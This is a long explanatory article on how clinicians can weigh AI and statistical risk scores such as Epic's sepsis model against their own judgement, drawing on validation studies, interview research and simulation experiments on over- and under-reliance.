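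Suppose the score is 30% and the clinician's estimate is 5%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The invented threshold for antibiotics was 10%, 5 points above the clinician's estimate, so antibiotics are justified if the clinician gives the score a weight of at least 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. The threshold for transfer to intensive care was 25%, 20 points above the estimate, so transfer requires a weight of at least 0.8. A bedside review, with a threshold of 2%, is justified at any weight because the clinician's estimate already exceeds the threshold. The hazardous procedure, with a threshold of 50%, is not justified at any weight because even the score is below the threshold.

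Clinicians need to trust the score more before taking actions with more serious downsides, because the risk thresholds for those actions are further from their own estimate. A clinician who gives the score and their own estimate equal weight would put the patient's risk at 17.5%, which is high enough for antibiotics but not for a transfer.

The calculation also works when the clinician is worried and the score is low. The last column of this table shows that case, with the two estimates swapped.

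| Action | Threshold | Score 30%, clinician 5% | Score 5%, clinician 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside review | 2% | Act at any weight | Act at any weight |
| Antibiotics | 10% | Act if the weight is at least 0.2 | Act unless the weight is above 0.8 |
| Intensive care | 25% | Act if the weight is at least 0.8 | Act unless the weight is above 0.2 |
| Hazardous procedure | 50% | Never act | Never act |

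A clinician needs only a little confidence in a low score to call off a transfer, but much more to withhold antibiotics from a patient who looks ill.

This calculation is an illustration and isn't meant for use on a ward round. It assumes that s and q are both probabilities of the same outcome over the same period, which a raw score often isn't. It also assumes that the true risk lies between the two estimates. This second assumption holds if w is the chance that the score is sound for this patient and q is the right estimate when the score isn't sound. It can be badly wrong when the two estimates are based on different evidence.

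### Has the score worked at this hospital?

Epic's sepsis model shows why a clinician shouldn't take a vendor's accuracy figures on trust. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. Dutta and colleagues recount that the model's AUROC in that test was 0.63, and that at the alert cut-off it caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

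Other hospitals got very different results. The review pooled three studies of the first version, covering about 920,000 patients or visits, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the results (99.7%) reflected real differences between settings rather than chance, so the average is a poor estimate for any one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues cite published values ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

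Even a true alert can come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. About 31% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point, but only 7.6% involved sepsis within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes.

The second version of the Epic sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second, which did better at every site and every cut-off. All four systems had tuned the second version, so we can't tell from this study how it performs without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a clinician who hears that the model is good or bad needs to ask which version their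 hospital runs.

A score's performance can also vary between hospitals in one health system. Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The AUROC of the Epic Deterioration Index ranged from 0.727 to 0.856 across the hospitals. eCART's ranged from 0.866 to 0.931, so its lowest AUROC was higher than the Epic index's highest. They also set each score's cut-off to catch about half of the deteriorations within 24 hours, as a NEWS score of 5 does. At those cut-offs, 17.3% of high eCART scores were followed by deterioration, compared with 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index.

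Two of the researchers receive royalties from eCART, and one of them owns part of the company that sells it. They also calculated the eCART scores from past records, while the Epic index had run live. eCART's lead is large, and neither fact makes the result wrong, but another hospital should test eCART before relying on it.

A local test also gives the clinician a value for s to use in the formula in place of the number on the screen. At the hospitals Dutta and colleagues studied, sepsis followed in 11.4% of visits in which the Epic score reached 9 or more. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it followed in 19.5% of stays in which the score reached 18 or more. These percentages are averages, so a patient just above the cut-off has a lower risk. The share of true alerts never passed 50%, however high the researchers set the cut-off. At those hospitals, the score alone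 could therefore hardly justify an action with a 50% threshold, even for a clinician who gave it full weight.

### Has it worked for patients like this one?

A score can perform well across a hospital but poorly for the kind of patient a clinician is treating. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) tested a deterioration score on 35,937 medical and 25,214 surgical admissions. The AUROC was 0.869 for medical patients and 0.677 for surgical patients. This means that when comparing a surgical patient who will deteriorate with one who won't, the score gives the higher risk to the wrong patient about one time in three, compared with about one time in eight for medical patients.

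A score's overall AUROC can be misleadingly high when many of the patients included are obviously well. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits, but 68% of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The second figure is more relevant to a ward doctor, since almost everyone on a ward was ill enough to need a bed.

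Calibration matters more than ranking because the formula uses the risk itself. Suppose a score of 30% is correct on average, but the actual risk is 40% for medical patients and 20% for surgical patients. If the clinician gives full weight to the correct figure for each group, a medical patient passes the 25% threshold for intensive care and a surgical patient does not. A hospital can check calibration by comparing predicted and observed risks for each large group of patients. For small groups, such as people with a rare disease, there may be too few outcomes to tell, and the clinician should give the score less weight.

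Clinicians should also give the score less weight when it lacks an important input. Epic advises against relying on its second sepsis model during a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count, a routine test that counts blood cells. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded those scores, which left between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, without a reliable prediction before the sepsis began. A low score in that hour, without a blood count, should give little reassurance. Wrong inputs can mislead as much as missing ones. If someone types a breathing rate of 16 as 61, the model may rate the patient as gravely ill, and only a person who counts the breaths will notice the error.

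### Does the score add anything to what clinicians already suspect?

A score is of little use if it becomes accurate only after a doctor has recognised the problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. It counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is, as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

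The researchers then took each patient's highest score up to three different points in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays and 5% of the alerts were true, so the hospital would have done about as well by picking patients at random. Before anyone had acted on it, that version of the score deserved almost no weight.

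One reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score would rise, and the model would appear to have predicted the sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, though. A model also has less data early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and medical history but no orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis that early is evidently hard, and the Epic model's reliance on orders made its drop larger. The test was also strict, because lactate was the first order in 47% of cases and doctors sometimes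 order it without particularly suspecting sepsis.

The second version does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. The typical true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Clinicians at these sites could see the alerts, so the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define a case. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model silently, and they found no drop in accuracy when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. They report no significant loss overall, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another accuracy measure improved in that comparison, so the mix of patients had probably changed. The second version seems to provide some warning of its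 own, but how much is uncertain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Leakage can mislead a clinician who treats the score as a second opinion. Suppose the average risk on a ward is 5%, and the clinician and the score each put a patient's risk at 30%. If their evidence is completely separate, the true risk is much higher than 30%, because two independent signs point the same way. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

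combined odds = odds from the score × odds from the clinician ÷ odds for an average patient.

A 30% risk is odds of 0.43 and a 5% risk is odds of 0.053, so the combined odds are about 3.5 (0.43 × 0.43 / 0.053), or a risk of 78%. But if the score is high only because the clinician has already ordered antibiotics, it adds no information, and the risk is still 30%. A clinician who takes the agreement as confirmation could justify the hazardous procedure by counting the same evidence twice.

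How much the score's evidence overlaps with what a clinician already knows depends on the clinician. CONCERN's coloured circles, for example, depend partly on how closely nurses have been watching the patient. A nurse who has been checking a patient every half hour out of worry therefore learns very little from a red circle, but a doctor who has not spoken to that nurse may learn a lot. It makes sense for the doctor to find out what produced the colour and, if it was the nurse's concern, to talk to the nurse.

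How the clinician arrived at their own estimate also matters. If they say 5% only because that is the ward's average, the estimate contains no information about this patient, and a well-validated score of 30% should replace it almost entirely. If they say 5% after examining the patient and finding a harmless reason for a fast pulse, the estimate should carry much more weight.

### When clinicians and a model disagree

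Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the scores they compared detect deterioration that clinicians have missed. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) came closer to an answer in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*. They collected 3,374 predictions from 172 doctors and nurses at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto during 960 hospital stays in 2019. On weekdays, a research assistant asked each clinician which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the stay. The hospital had no early warning system at the time, so a score could not have influenced the answers.

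The researchers compared these answers with the highest risk their model had given the patient in the previous 48 hours. They repeatedly picked one clinician's prediction at random for each stay and reported the typical result across these draws.

| | Patients | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model both predicted high risk | 11 | 60.0% |
| Only the model did | 23 | 34.8% |
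| Only the clinician did | 54 | 26.5% |
| Neither did | 872 | 3.7% |

The model and the clinicians mostly flagged different patients as high risk. If a hospital had responded whenever either of them predicted high risk, it would have caught 49% of the deaths and transfers, which is 16 percentage points more than the clinicians caught alone and 24 more than the model did. It would also have had about two false alarms for each true one.

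The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much weight the score deserves. Among patients the model put at high risk, about 43% died or went to intensive care. Among those whose clinicians were not worried, about 4.5% did. Among patients in both groups, 34.8% did, and the formula gives that figure when the weight on the score is about 0.8. For patients whom only the clinician thought were at high risk, the same calculation gives the score a weight of about 0.2. So when the model and the clinician disagreed, whichever predicted high risk deserved about four fifths of the weight.

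The 60% in the first row is higher than both the 43% for the model's high-risk patients and the 32% for the clinicians', so no weight between 0 and 1 produces it. The odds formula would predict about 84% if the model and the clinicians had used entirely separate evidence, and the figure would have stayed near 43% if the clinicians had added nothing to the model. The true overlap in their evidence seems to be somewhere between these two cases, but 11 patients are far too few to say exactly where.

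These results favour taking a high score seriously even when the patient looks fine, but they do not justify sending that patient straight to intensive care. The outcome could come at any point in the stay, and in this cohort the median time from the model's first high-risk prediction to the event was 117 hours, or nearly five days. Closer monitoring is a more sensible response to a risk spread over such a long period.

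The study is weaker as a comparison of clinicians with the model. The model's AUROC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, but AUROC measures how well predictions rank patients by risk, and the clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could only answer yes or no. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the two were about equal, at 0.33 for the clinicians and 0.32 for the model. Clinicians were better at predicting deaths, and the model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care. Four of the researchers had also co-invented a similar warning system that a start-up acquired.

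Even together, the clinicians and the model missed about half of the deaths and transfers. The 872 patients whom neither rated as high risk had a low event rate, but there were so many of them that they accounted for about 32 of the 61 events. A low score is reassuring for an individual patient when the clinician isn't worried either, but it doesn't mean that the ward can stop monitoring these patients.

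### The label and the decision to treat

A clinician who fully trusts a score can still misuse it if the outcome it predicts is not the one that matters for the decision. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues surveyed 153 clinicians at three American medical centres. The clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

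A model that perfectly predicted whether a patient would meet that definition within the next four hours would correctly give the patient a very low risk seven hours before the patient met it, which is when the average clinician in the survey would start antibiotics. A clinician who gave that low score a weight of more than 0.8 might hold the antibiotics back. Retraining the model to predict the label more accurately wouldn't help.

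Written cases are easier than real ones, and clinicians may not act as early on a busy ward. In the Michigan data, which used a different definition of sepsis, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. All eight cases in the survey were sepsis, so we can't tell from it how many people without sepsis would have received antibiotics under the same policy. The seven-hour figure is therefore not a target for treatment, but it suggests that a clinician should find out what a score predicts, and how far ahead, before letting a low value delay treatment.

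### Flagging predictions that deserve less trust

Everything so far helps to decide how much weight to give a score in a hospital or a group of patients. Some methods also try to warn when a single prediction is unreliable, but many scores come with no such warning. Kamran and colleagues point out that the first Epic sepsis model gives one number for the risk and doesn't indicate how uncertain it is.

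*Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a method that its developers tested on GRACE, a risk score for patients with heart attacks and related conditions. They built a second risk model from the same data, ran both on a separate set of patients, and ranked the patients by how much the two predictions differed. GRACE did little better than random guessing for the 1% of patients with the largest disagreement, but performed about as well as in earlier studies for everyone else.

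Two reasonable models built from the same data should give similar predictions for patients who are common in those data. When the predictions differ widely, the data probably contain few people like this patient, and the models are extrapolating differently. The method needs only summary statistics from the original data, so a hospital could apply it to a score without having the full records behind it. The developers suggest adding the warning to existing risk calculators to tell clinicians when not to use the result. In the formula, the weight then drops to zero and the clinician falls back on q.

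Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because models built from the same records can share the same mistake, for example if the label was wrong or someone entered the wrong blood pressure. A warning that covers only the worst 1% of predictions leaves the clinician to judge the other 99% by other means.

Suppose one patient's risk is almost certainly close to 30%, while another's could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, with 30% as the best estimate. If the clinician has to act immediately, the threshold rule treats the two patients alike, because it uses only the average risk. But more information could easily change the decision for the second patient and probably won't for the first, so a wide range is mainly a reason to check before acting.

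### A bedside check before a costly action

The easiest check is usually to examine the patient. Suppose the clinician gives the 30% score half weight, which makes the working risk 17.5%. Suppose also that an examination finds worrying signs in 70% of patients who will deteriorate and 15% of those who will not. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 such patients, 175 will deteriorate. The examination finds signs in about 123 of them and about 124 of the other 825. The risk is therefore about 50% for a patient with signs and about 7% for a patient without them.

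Before the examination, the best choice for all 1,000 patients was antibiotics but no transfer. After it, the patients with signs should go to intensive care, and the rest need neither antibiotics nor transfer. Transferring only those with signs does as much good as transferring 81 patients who need it and nobody else. Transferring all 1,000 would do more harm than good.

The examination is worth this much only if it finds something new. Rereading the vital signs on the chart repeats what the model has used. Clinicians learn more by looking for things the model lacks, such as confusion, pale skin or a relative who says the patient is not themselves, and by remeasuring whichever input raised the score. Wong and colleagues recommend a similar step for Epic's sepsis alerts, in which a bedside nurse, or the team in a short discussion, separates true alerts from false ones.

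If nobody can see the patient for two hours, the clinician may do better to start antibiotics based on the working risk of 17.5% and wait to decide about intensive care until someone has seen the patient.

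## What leads clinicians to believe a score or set it aside?

Clinicians judge a score by what they have seen it get right or wrong, what colleagues think of it and what they find when they examine the patient. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, in which clinicians describe what they think they do, and from experiments with written cases or simulated patients.

### Confirming a warning at the bedside

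TREWS is a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used it for at least six months at a 285-bed American hospital. The physicians treated an alert as a reason to think about the patient again, but followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. An emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and several physicians stressed how much they learned at the bedside.

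None of the 20 clinicians fully understood how the model worked, but this didn't deter them from using it. Some thought it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. The TREWS page starred the measurements that mattered most to each alert, but clinicians were busy and had little time to explore such features. They also didn't expect that knowing the logic behind an alert would change their decision.

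The clinicians came to trust the system after watching it handle different kinds of patient, hearing a colleague or head of department recommend it, or reading about how its developers tested it. One physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled their own, which matters because a score's accuracy varies so much between hospitals. The clinicians also trusted the new system more because the old alert had been so bad. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after someone had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

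Reasons for trusting a score may depend on the decision. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* draws on 40 interviews with patients and physicians about an algorithm that predicts survival with an implanted heart pump. Accuracy, validity and the quality of the training data mattered most to them, and endorsement by others mattered less. People usually have more time to read the evidence when deciding about a heart pump than when responding to a sepsis alert, which might explain the difference.

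The TREWS interviews probably give a favourable picture, because uptake was unusually high at the one hospital studied, the participants had agreed to be interviewed, and some of the researchers had helped develop the system. Interviews also can't show whether an alert influenced someone who believes it did not. These physicians said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but did not sway them.

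### Early warnings are harder to check

The developers of TREWS could have sent alerts earlier. After hearing from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, they made the system wait until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction, so that whoever answered the alert could see evidence of a problem. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped clinicians accept the system.

Because organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis, a patient may already have the condition by the time the delayed alert predicts it. If every hour's delay in treatment raises mortality, a late alert that clinicians believe could be less useful than an earlier one they would have doubted.

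But an early warning only helps if someone acts on it, and a bedside examination is less useful for deciding whether to act when few patients have signs yet. In the last section's example, 70% of the patients who would deteriorate had worrying signs, as did 15% of the other patients, so a normal examination lowered the risk from 17.5% to about 7%. If the warning comes so early that only 20% of the patients who will deteriorate have signs, a normal examination lowers the risk only to about 17%, and an abnormal one raises it only to about 22%. Both results are above the 10% threshold for antibiotics and below the 25% threshold for intensive care, so the examination doesn't change either decision.

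A clinician used to later alerts could easily examine the patient, find nothing, put the risk at 7% and withhold antibiotics, when by these invented figures the patient should have them. They would be wrongly treating a normal examination as evidence against the forecast, since the patient may not look ill yet even if the forecast is correct.

Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Their answers included evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital without trial evidence could use the early score only to order closer monitoring, and alert the doctor once symptoms appear.

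Sandhu and colleagues found that the nurses who ran Sepsis Watch at Duke often waited for more results to appear in the chart before telephoning the physician, because they felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on very little information. The model was already accurate within the first hour of a patient's arrival, so waiting reduced the benefit of its early predictions.

### What personal experience can and can't show

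Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses, starting four months after Sepsis Watch began. The nurses thought the model was accurate and much better than the scores they had used before. The physicians were less convinced. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and said many of the false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease.

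Part of the gap may come from what each group could see. The nurses watched every patient in the department, and the project team gave them data on how well the programme was doing. Each physician saw only their own patients and the calls about them. Several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. Involvement could matter too, since three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians.

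Personal experience is a poor test of a score because each clinician sees so few alerts. If 30% of a hospital's alerts are true, about one clinician in six will find that their first five are all false (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and may reasonably conclude that the system is useless. Chance can also make a worthless alert look useful. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, an alert that fires at random will be right about 5% of the time. About 40% of clinicians will then see at least one success in their first ten alerts, and may trust the alert for years if that patient was memorable.

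Some of the Duke physicians said that even when they did not trust a prediction, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. This fits the idea that how strongly clinicians must believe a score before acting on it depends on the action.

### Do explanations help clinicians trust the right predictions?

Many developers hope to solve the problem of trust by adding explanations, such as a list of the measurements that raised the score or a coloured patch on the part of an X-ray that the model relied on. An explanation helps with this if it makes clinicians more likely to accept correct predictions and to reject wrong ones, which is different from making them like the system more.

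Clinicians say they want explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated them as important both before and after trying several kinds. But *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that after an explanation, 57% of participants understood no better why the model disagreed with them, and 17% understood less. Even when the model agreed with their first decision, the explanation left up to 35% less reassured. An explanation can show that the model reached the same answer for a reason the clinician finds odd.

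The best way to test whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors is to show them a model that is deliberately wrong. Jabbour and colleagues did this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without a model, then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants would also see an explanation based on the X-ray.

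| | No model | Model without explanation | Model with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' share of correct diagnoses by about 11 percentage points, nearly four times the gain from the standard model. Adding explanations to the biased model raised the share by about two points, a difference small enough to be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

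The explanations could have alerted clinicians to the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to disregard the prediction, but most evidently did not notice it or did not know how to interpret it.

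These results also give a rough idea of how reliable a model has to be. If a share b of its predictions are biased like those in the experiment, and clinicians respond as these did, the model helps as long as 2.9 × (1 − b) is greater than 11.3 × b. Clinicians would therefore do better without the model if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased. With explanations, the limit rises to about one in three, but that increase is no more certain than the two points it is based on.

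There is little good evidence so far that more sophisticated explanations than a coloured patch on an X-ray work better. A systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the prediction to change did better than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, its 118 participants were not experts, and higher trust is useful only if the predictions are reliable.

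Explanations may matter less for a risk score than for an image. A radiologist can check whether the patch highlighted by the model contains a tumour. A ward doctor who is told that a fast pulse and a high lactate raised the score learns something about the model, but usually already knew about the pulse and the lactate.

### Four ways of responding to treatment advice

Clinicians can accept some parts of treatment advice and not others, whereas they can only believe or doubt a risk score. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis on a screen, using cases drawn from real records. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

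The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 18,143 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses leads to the best survival. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done. Each participant treated the first patient without advice, the second with advice alone, the third with advice and a chart of the measurements behind the patient's group, and the fourth with advice and a chart comparing five treatments.

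Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements, but the chart had no visible effect on what they chose. They made the same choice as the model about 42% of the time with or without a chart, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Because everyone saw the versions in the same order, growing familiarity could explain some of the increase in ratings.

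The recordings suggested four patterns:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice. It did not affect any of their decisions, although it sometimes made them less sure.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the fluids and refuse the vasopressor, change the dose, or agree to the drug but wait two hours to see whether fluids were enough.
- Three considered it as a whole. They followed it when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident.
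- Two relied on it, accepting at least part of the advice every time.

Even the negotiators did not use the advice in half their decisions. Across all four groups, the advice had no effect on 45 of 72 decisions. Seniority did not seem to explain the pattern, and both clinicians who relied on the advice were senior physicians.

The clinicians' objections were often good ones. The model's third level of fluid was 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". The levels were so low because the researchers had divided the recorded doses into equal-sized groups, and most four-hour periods in the records involved very little fluid. Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responded to extra fluid, but the model had no access to such tests. The chart showed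 why the model had put the patient in a particular group, but the clinicians wanted to know why patients in that group should get the recommended treatment.

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the most appropriate of the four responses. It lets clinicians use bedside knowledge, and it is how people normally treat a colleague's opinion. But partial agreement can be less safe than it feels, because the model rates whole combinations of treatments. A clinician who follows the model's fluid recommendation but not its vasopressor recommendation has chosen a different combination, which the model may rate poorly.

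### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Over-reliance means following advice that makes a decision worse, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have made it better. Researchers need to know the right answer to measure either. Jabbour and colleagues knew it and found clear over-reliance. The clinicians who ignored the AI Clinician are harder to judge, and may have been right to ignore it, because nobody knows which doses were best for those patients.

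Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how physicians respond to plainly dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses that the researchers had invented. The physicians believed that the advice came from a system that had done well on past records but had never had a live trial.

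After each case, the physicians said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. So physicians can tell unsafe advice from safe advice, though they would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations through.

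How well this would protect patients depends on how often the advice is unsafe. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe, and about 59% of the stops were of unsafe advice. If a real system gave unsafe advice one time in 20, then out of 1,000 recommendations the same physicians would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the stops would be of unsafe advice, for the same reason that most alerts on a ward are false. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, because the physician's own plan may have been just as good. But if the system is better than usual care, patients would lose much of the benefit because of those 276 stops.

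Physicians were probably more careful in the experiment than they would be on a real ward. They had no time pressure, they had just written down their own plan, and being asked about stopping the system was likely to make them suspicious. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, whereas Jabbour's biased model gave wrong but believable diagnoses, which may be why it misled so many more people.

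Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each dose:

weight = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose).

The weight physicians gave the advice, defined as in the last section and calculated from what they did, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But a similar weight can do far more harm when the advice is extreme. Suppose a physician's first choice of vasopressor dose is 0.10 units and the weight is 0.1. Advice of 0.14 moves the dose to 0.104, which hardly matters, but advice of 0.50 moves it to 0.14. On average, vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour).

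A physician can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dose and still move towards the machine's dose. This is a reason for some caution about some TREWS physicians' statements that alerts did not sway them.

Explanations did not seem to help here either. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the recordings in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Physicians made about 37% more fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the advice screen when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with only 19 physicians, that difference could be due to chance. The explanations a physician rated as useful were not the ones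 they had looked at most, so ratings are a doubtful guide to whether an explanation works.

Experience with a model can also make clinicians more wary of it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of estimating gestational age from scans, participants rated their comfort with using machine learning at 4.3 out of 5 beforehand and 3.5 afterwards. This drop does not show whether their trust became more accurate. The newer experiments are more realistic than the earlier ones and use better measurements, but they still do not support the claim that explanations produce appropriate trust.

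### When clinicians believe the score and still don't act

A clinician who does nothing after an alert may still have believed it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study with written cases, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a model's predictions made clinicians' estimates of survival more accurate but did not change their decisions about referring patients to palliative care or discussing future care. A more accurate estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold for acting, and many of these estimates may not have. The decision may also depend on things a risk score doesn't measure, such as what the patient wants.

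Clinicians also set scores aside because of false alarms. After too many useless alerts, they tend to pay less attention to every alert, which is called alert fatigue. The Duke physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that pop-up alerts in the electronic record slowed them down and that they were more likely to ignore these alerts. A telephone call from a nurse held their attention better, partly because the nurse had already screened the case. These are the physicians' own accounts, so they are better evidence that alert fatigue exists than of how large it is.

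Physicians can find an accurate alert useless when they have already considered the risk it flags. One Duke physician complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a nurse would call an hour later to say that Sepsis Watch had rated the patient high risk. The physician had already thought of infection and decided that it did not justify full sepsis treatment. Several physicians thought the tool would help more in hospitals where staff think about sepsis less often. The team later stopped requiring nurses to call if the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

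Alert fatigue and disbelief need different remedies. If doctors have stopped reading alerts, they won't notice that a new version of the model is better, so the hospital has to cut the number of alerts first. Doctors who read the alerts but doubt them need evidence of how well the model works on the hospital's own patients.

Workload can stop clinicians from acting on a score even when they don't doubt it. The Duke nurses sometimes could not reach a physician who was resuscitating another patient, and one nurse described waiting an hour or two. A physician said of the calls that "every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow". The patient-centred threshold leaves out the harm of these interruptions because it falls on other patients. But some TREWS users found that the system saved them effort by monitoring patients for them. Giddings, Joseph and colleagues reviewed 41 articles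 in *Factors influencing clinician and patient interaction with machine learning-based risk prediction models* and found that fears of extra work did not always come true. The effect on workload probably depends largely on whether a system adds a task or replaces one.

Hierarchy affects whether a clinician who believes a score can act on it. The Sepsis Watch nurses could see the score but could not order antibiotics, and they were reluctant to press a physician they had never met. One said that telling an emergency physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Another deferred to physicians who were not worried, because they had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. Deferring is often reasonable, but it means that a physician's doubt can keep a score from being acted on even when the nurse believes it.

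In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried that a system could be wrong while sounding confident, and a consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question it. The London simulation gives the surgeon's fear only limited support. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians, and would have stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for senior physicians. But when the nurse in the simulation argued for letting an unsafe recommendation go ahead, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. Junior doctors may be safe enough with such a system as long as they can ask someone senior.

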